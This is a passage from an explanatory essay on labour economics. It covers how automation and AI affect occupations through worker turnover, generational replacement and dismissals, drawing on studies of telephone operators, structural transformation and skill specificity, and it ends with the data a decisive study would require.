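|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 62% | 40 |
| 4.3% | 78% | 33 |
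| 10% | 90% | 11 |
| 15% | 94% | 0 |

Retirement alone would produce the lowest rate if workers were spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65. The next rate comes from the Swedish finding that 29 per cent of workers were in the same occupation after 28 years, which implies average departures of about 4.3 per cent a year. The true rate was probably higher, because anyone who left and came back counts as having stayed. One in ten is roughly the rate American projections imply for bank tellers. Most occupations could therefore shrink at the slow rate without dismissals, but the fast rate would require dismissals in many of them.

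These averages assume that the decline is spread evenly across employers. If it happens through closures instead, as with bank branches, nearly everyone at the closing workplaces can lose their jobs even when the overall decline is slow.

Newcomers can also lose out when nobody is dismissed. At 10 per cent turnover, an occupation with a steady 100 jobs would offer 300 openings over 30 years. If it lost a quarter of its jobs over that time without dismissals, it would offer about 237, or 63 fewer. Employers would leave 25 vacancies unfilled, and another 38 would never arise because there would be fewer workers to leave. The difference can be much larger in a job with high turnover. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that a telephone company might have hired 400 women over ten years to maintain a staff of 100 operators.

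Departures ease the adjustment only if the people who leave have somewhere to go. Suppose that 10 per cent of the workers in an office occupation leave each year, with 6 per cent moving to other office jobs and 4 per cent leaving office work altogether. If all office occupations are halving over five years, moves between them don't help, because each one fills a post that another displaced worker could have taken. Only the 4 per cent who leave office work reduce the number of dismissals. Dismissals over the five years then come to about 35 per 100 original jobs, compared with 11 if only the one occupation were halving. Workers may also become less willing to resign when other employers stop hiring, which lowers the departure rate when employers most need it to be high.

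In *Employment Projections* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or about 0.4 per cent a year. Many times that share of workers leave such jobs in an ordinary year, so the decline could happen without layoffs. But the forecast is weak evidence that AI will displace few office workers, because the bureau assumes that technology will advance in line with past experience. It acknowledges that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster. It also notes that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers take time to work out how to use it.

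### How much of the change newcomers carry

If existing workers rarely change occupation, the job mix can shift only as fast as one generation replaces another. Researchers estimate how much of the shift comes from workers changing occupation and how much from generational replacement by following birth cohorts through repeated surveys. They don't need to follow individuals, because each survey can sample different people born in the same decade.

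Suppose a country's workforce consists of three equal generations, with 55, 50 and 45 per cent of their members in farming, from oldest to youngest, an average of 50. The oldest generation retires, and a new one starts work with 35 per cent in farming. The share falls from 50 to 40 per cent in the second generation and from 45 to 35 per cent in the third. The new average is 36.7 per cent, a fall of 13.3 points. Half of the fall comes from replacing the oldest generation with the new one, and half from changes within the two continuing generations.

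The split seems to be about as even in real economies. Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, used surveys from 47 countries to study the movement of workers between broad sectors of the economy. More than half of it happened between cohorts, as new generations chose different sectors from older ones. Half of the rest happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. People over 30 therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the total.

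Porzio and colleagues found that new cohorts accounted for nearly half of the worldwide decline in agricultural employment during the twentieth century. Their share differed widely between countries. According to VoxDev's *Human capital growth*, most of the decline in Brazil came from men leaving agriculture during their working lives, while Indonesia followed a different pattern.

These figures support the view that the job mix can change a great deal while most established workers stay where they are. But they can't show how many workers technology displaced. They cover broad sectors, so they miss moves within a sector, such as a typist becoming a cashier in services. They also include changes with other causes, such as richer households spending more on services. And a change within a cohort is a net figure, so it could reflect farmers who found factory jobs or farmers who stopped working.

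In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) offer an explanation for why newcomers account for more of the change in some periods than in others. Their central idea is *skill specificity*, or how much the skills a new technology requires differ from those workers elsewhere already have. They compared American men's employment after 1900, when electricity and assembly lines spread through manufacturing, with men's employment after 1980, when information technology spread. For each period, they identified the occupations most concentrated in the industries that used the new technology. These included machinists and toolmakers in the earlier period and scientists and managers in the later one.

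Employment in the occupations most exposed to the manufacturing technologies grew quickly after 1900. Over 40 years, an occupation with exposure one standard deviation higher gained roughly 20 per cent more employment. The equivalent gain for information technology was only about 10 per cent, and almost all of it came after 2000. Pay in the occupations most exposed to information technology had already risen quickly in the 1980s. This suggests that employers wanted more people long before enough people had the skills. If demand had risen slowly, pay would have risen slowly too.

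The age pattern also differed. After 1900, the employment response among men aged 16 to 29 was 21 per cent larger than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, it was 124 per cent larger, and the response among the older men was too small to distinguish from zero.

To measure skill specificity, Adão and colleagues compared how much manual, routine and cognitive work each occupation involves. The distance between two occupations is:

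distance = Σ (task's share in one occupation) × log (its share in that occupation ÷ its share in the other)

Suppose a clerk's work is 10 per cent manual, 70 per cent routine and 20 per cent cognitive. The distance to a factory job with shares of 20, 70 and 10 per cent is 0.07. The distance to a programming job with shares of 10, 20 and 70 per cent is 0.63, nine times as far. By this measure, the occupations that gained from information technology were further from the rest of the economy than those that had gained from the manufacturing technologies.

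In their model, the greater this distance, the more the change in the job mix depends on newcomers. If few clerks can become programmers, employers compete for the existing programmers, and programmers' pay rises. Students, who can still choose what to learn, see the higher pay and train as programmers. The harder it is for existing workers to move, the more pay rises and the stronger the incentive for newcomers. The change then takes decades, because older workers have to retire first. The gains also arrive later and go mostly to future generations.

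This is a persuasive account of the two periods, but parts of the evidence are thin. Adão and colleagues set existing workers' ability to move to zero for the later period because the older men had not moved, so it is not an independent test that the model reproduces that fact. They measured the task content of jobs in 1900 using ratings from much later in the century. Within the later period, employment grew less in exposed occupations with unusual tasks, as the theory predicts, but the estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

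The age groups also don't match incumbents and entrants. Everyone aged 30 to 64 at the end of the period had been 27 or younger in 1980. A separate analysis by birth cohort addresses this problem and supports the same conclusion, attributing the shift towards occupations that use information technology entirely to differences between cohorts. The results cover only men, although women held most clerical jobs. The theory addresses who fills the growing occupations but not how much people lose in the shrinking ones.

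### Two outcomes of one adjustment

Researchers have good reason to treat the job-mix shift and worker displacement as separate quantities, because they concern different people and one can be large while the other is small. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among young women who reached working age after a cutover, but clear losses among existing operators. A single average for all women would have hidden this difference. A government deciding whether to pay for retraining or change what schools teach also needs to know which group has been harmed.

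The case against is that the two depend on each other, so neither can be treated as the effect that a technology has by itself. An employer that cuts posts can do it by dismissing people or by leaving vacancies unfilled:

posts cut = dismissals + vacancies left unfilled

Suppose a firm with 100 bookkeepers needs only 90, and six retire or quit. If the firm hires nobody, it dismisses four. If it hires three graduates who know the new software, it dismisses seven. The technology and the final headcount are the same in both cases, but how the loss is divided between old and young depends on the firm's hiring policy. The German robot study appears to show this trade-off across whole regions, because existing workers stayed longer at their plants while fewer young people started in factories.

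Wages also link the two groups. In the model by Adão and colleagues, newcomers respond more strongly because existing workers can't move. As newcomers fill the growing occupations, pay there falls again. A policy that helped clerks retrain as programmers would therefore also make programming less attractive to students. Adding an estimate for existing workers to one for newcomers would not give the total effect of a technology, because each estimate depends on what the other group did.

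Researchers can therefore measure the two outcomes separately, but they can't assume that either would stay the same if the other changed. In the telephone study, the company had years of notice and high turnover, and there were other local employers. A faster switch could have produced the same fall in operator jobs with more dismissals. Feigenbaum and Gross similarly describe a continuum on which workers with the least time to adjust lose the most and future generations adapt more easily.

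Losses to people who would have entered an occupation will always be harder to measure than losses to those already in it, because no record identifies the would-be entrants. Researchers can only compare whole cohorts, and a heavy loss to a few people may barely change a cohort's average.

### The data a decisive study would need

A decisive study would follow everyone of working age in a country, and everyone who later reached that age, from several years before a technology arrived until at least ten years afterwards. It would count years without earnings as zero instead of leaving them out. It would also need data on hours worked, why each job ended, and what young people had applied to study. Whenever officials revised the list of occupations, they would have to code the same people under both the old and new lists for a few years, so that researchers could tell real moves between occupations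 from changes in labels.

The researchers would also need to know when each workplace began using the technology and for which tasks. Exposure scores show only what a technology could do. The Danish study of chatbots comes closest, because it combines surveys of actual use with monthly earnings records, but its data end in December 2024.

Researchers could detect effects on the comparison group only if adoption varied both between regions and between firms within each region. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to local business conditions, 80 per cent of firms adopted a technology in some regions and 20 per cent in others. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same region would show the direct effect on adopters' workers. Comparing non-adopters in the two kinds of region would show whether displaced workers or stronger competitors were affecting these firms. A government could create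 such variation by introducing software into public offices in stages, but it couldn't easily do so for a technology that private firms can already buy.

The study would have to be large. Even the telephone estimate for young women was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that none of the lost operator jobs were replaced. Feigenbaum and Gross would have needed more than three times as much data of the same kind to have a good chance of detecting the small fall in employment that this would have caused. They had 261 cities that switched, and almost no later technology has arrived in so many places on known and different dates.
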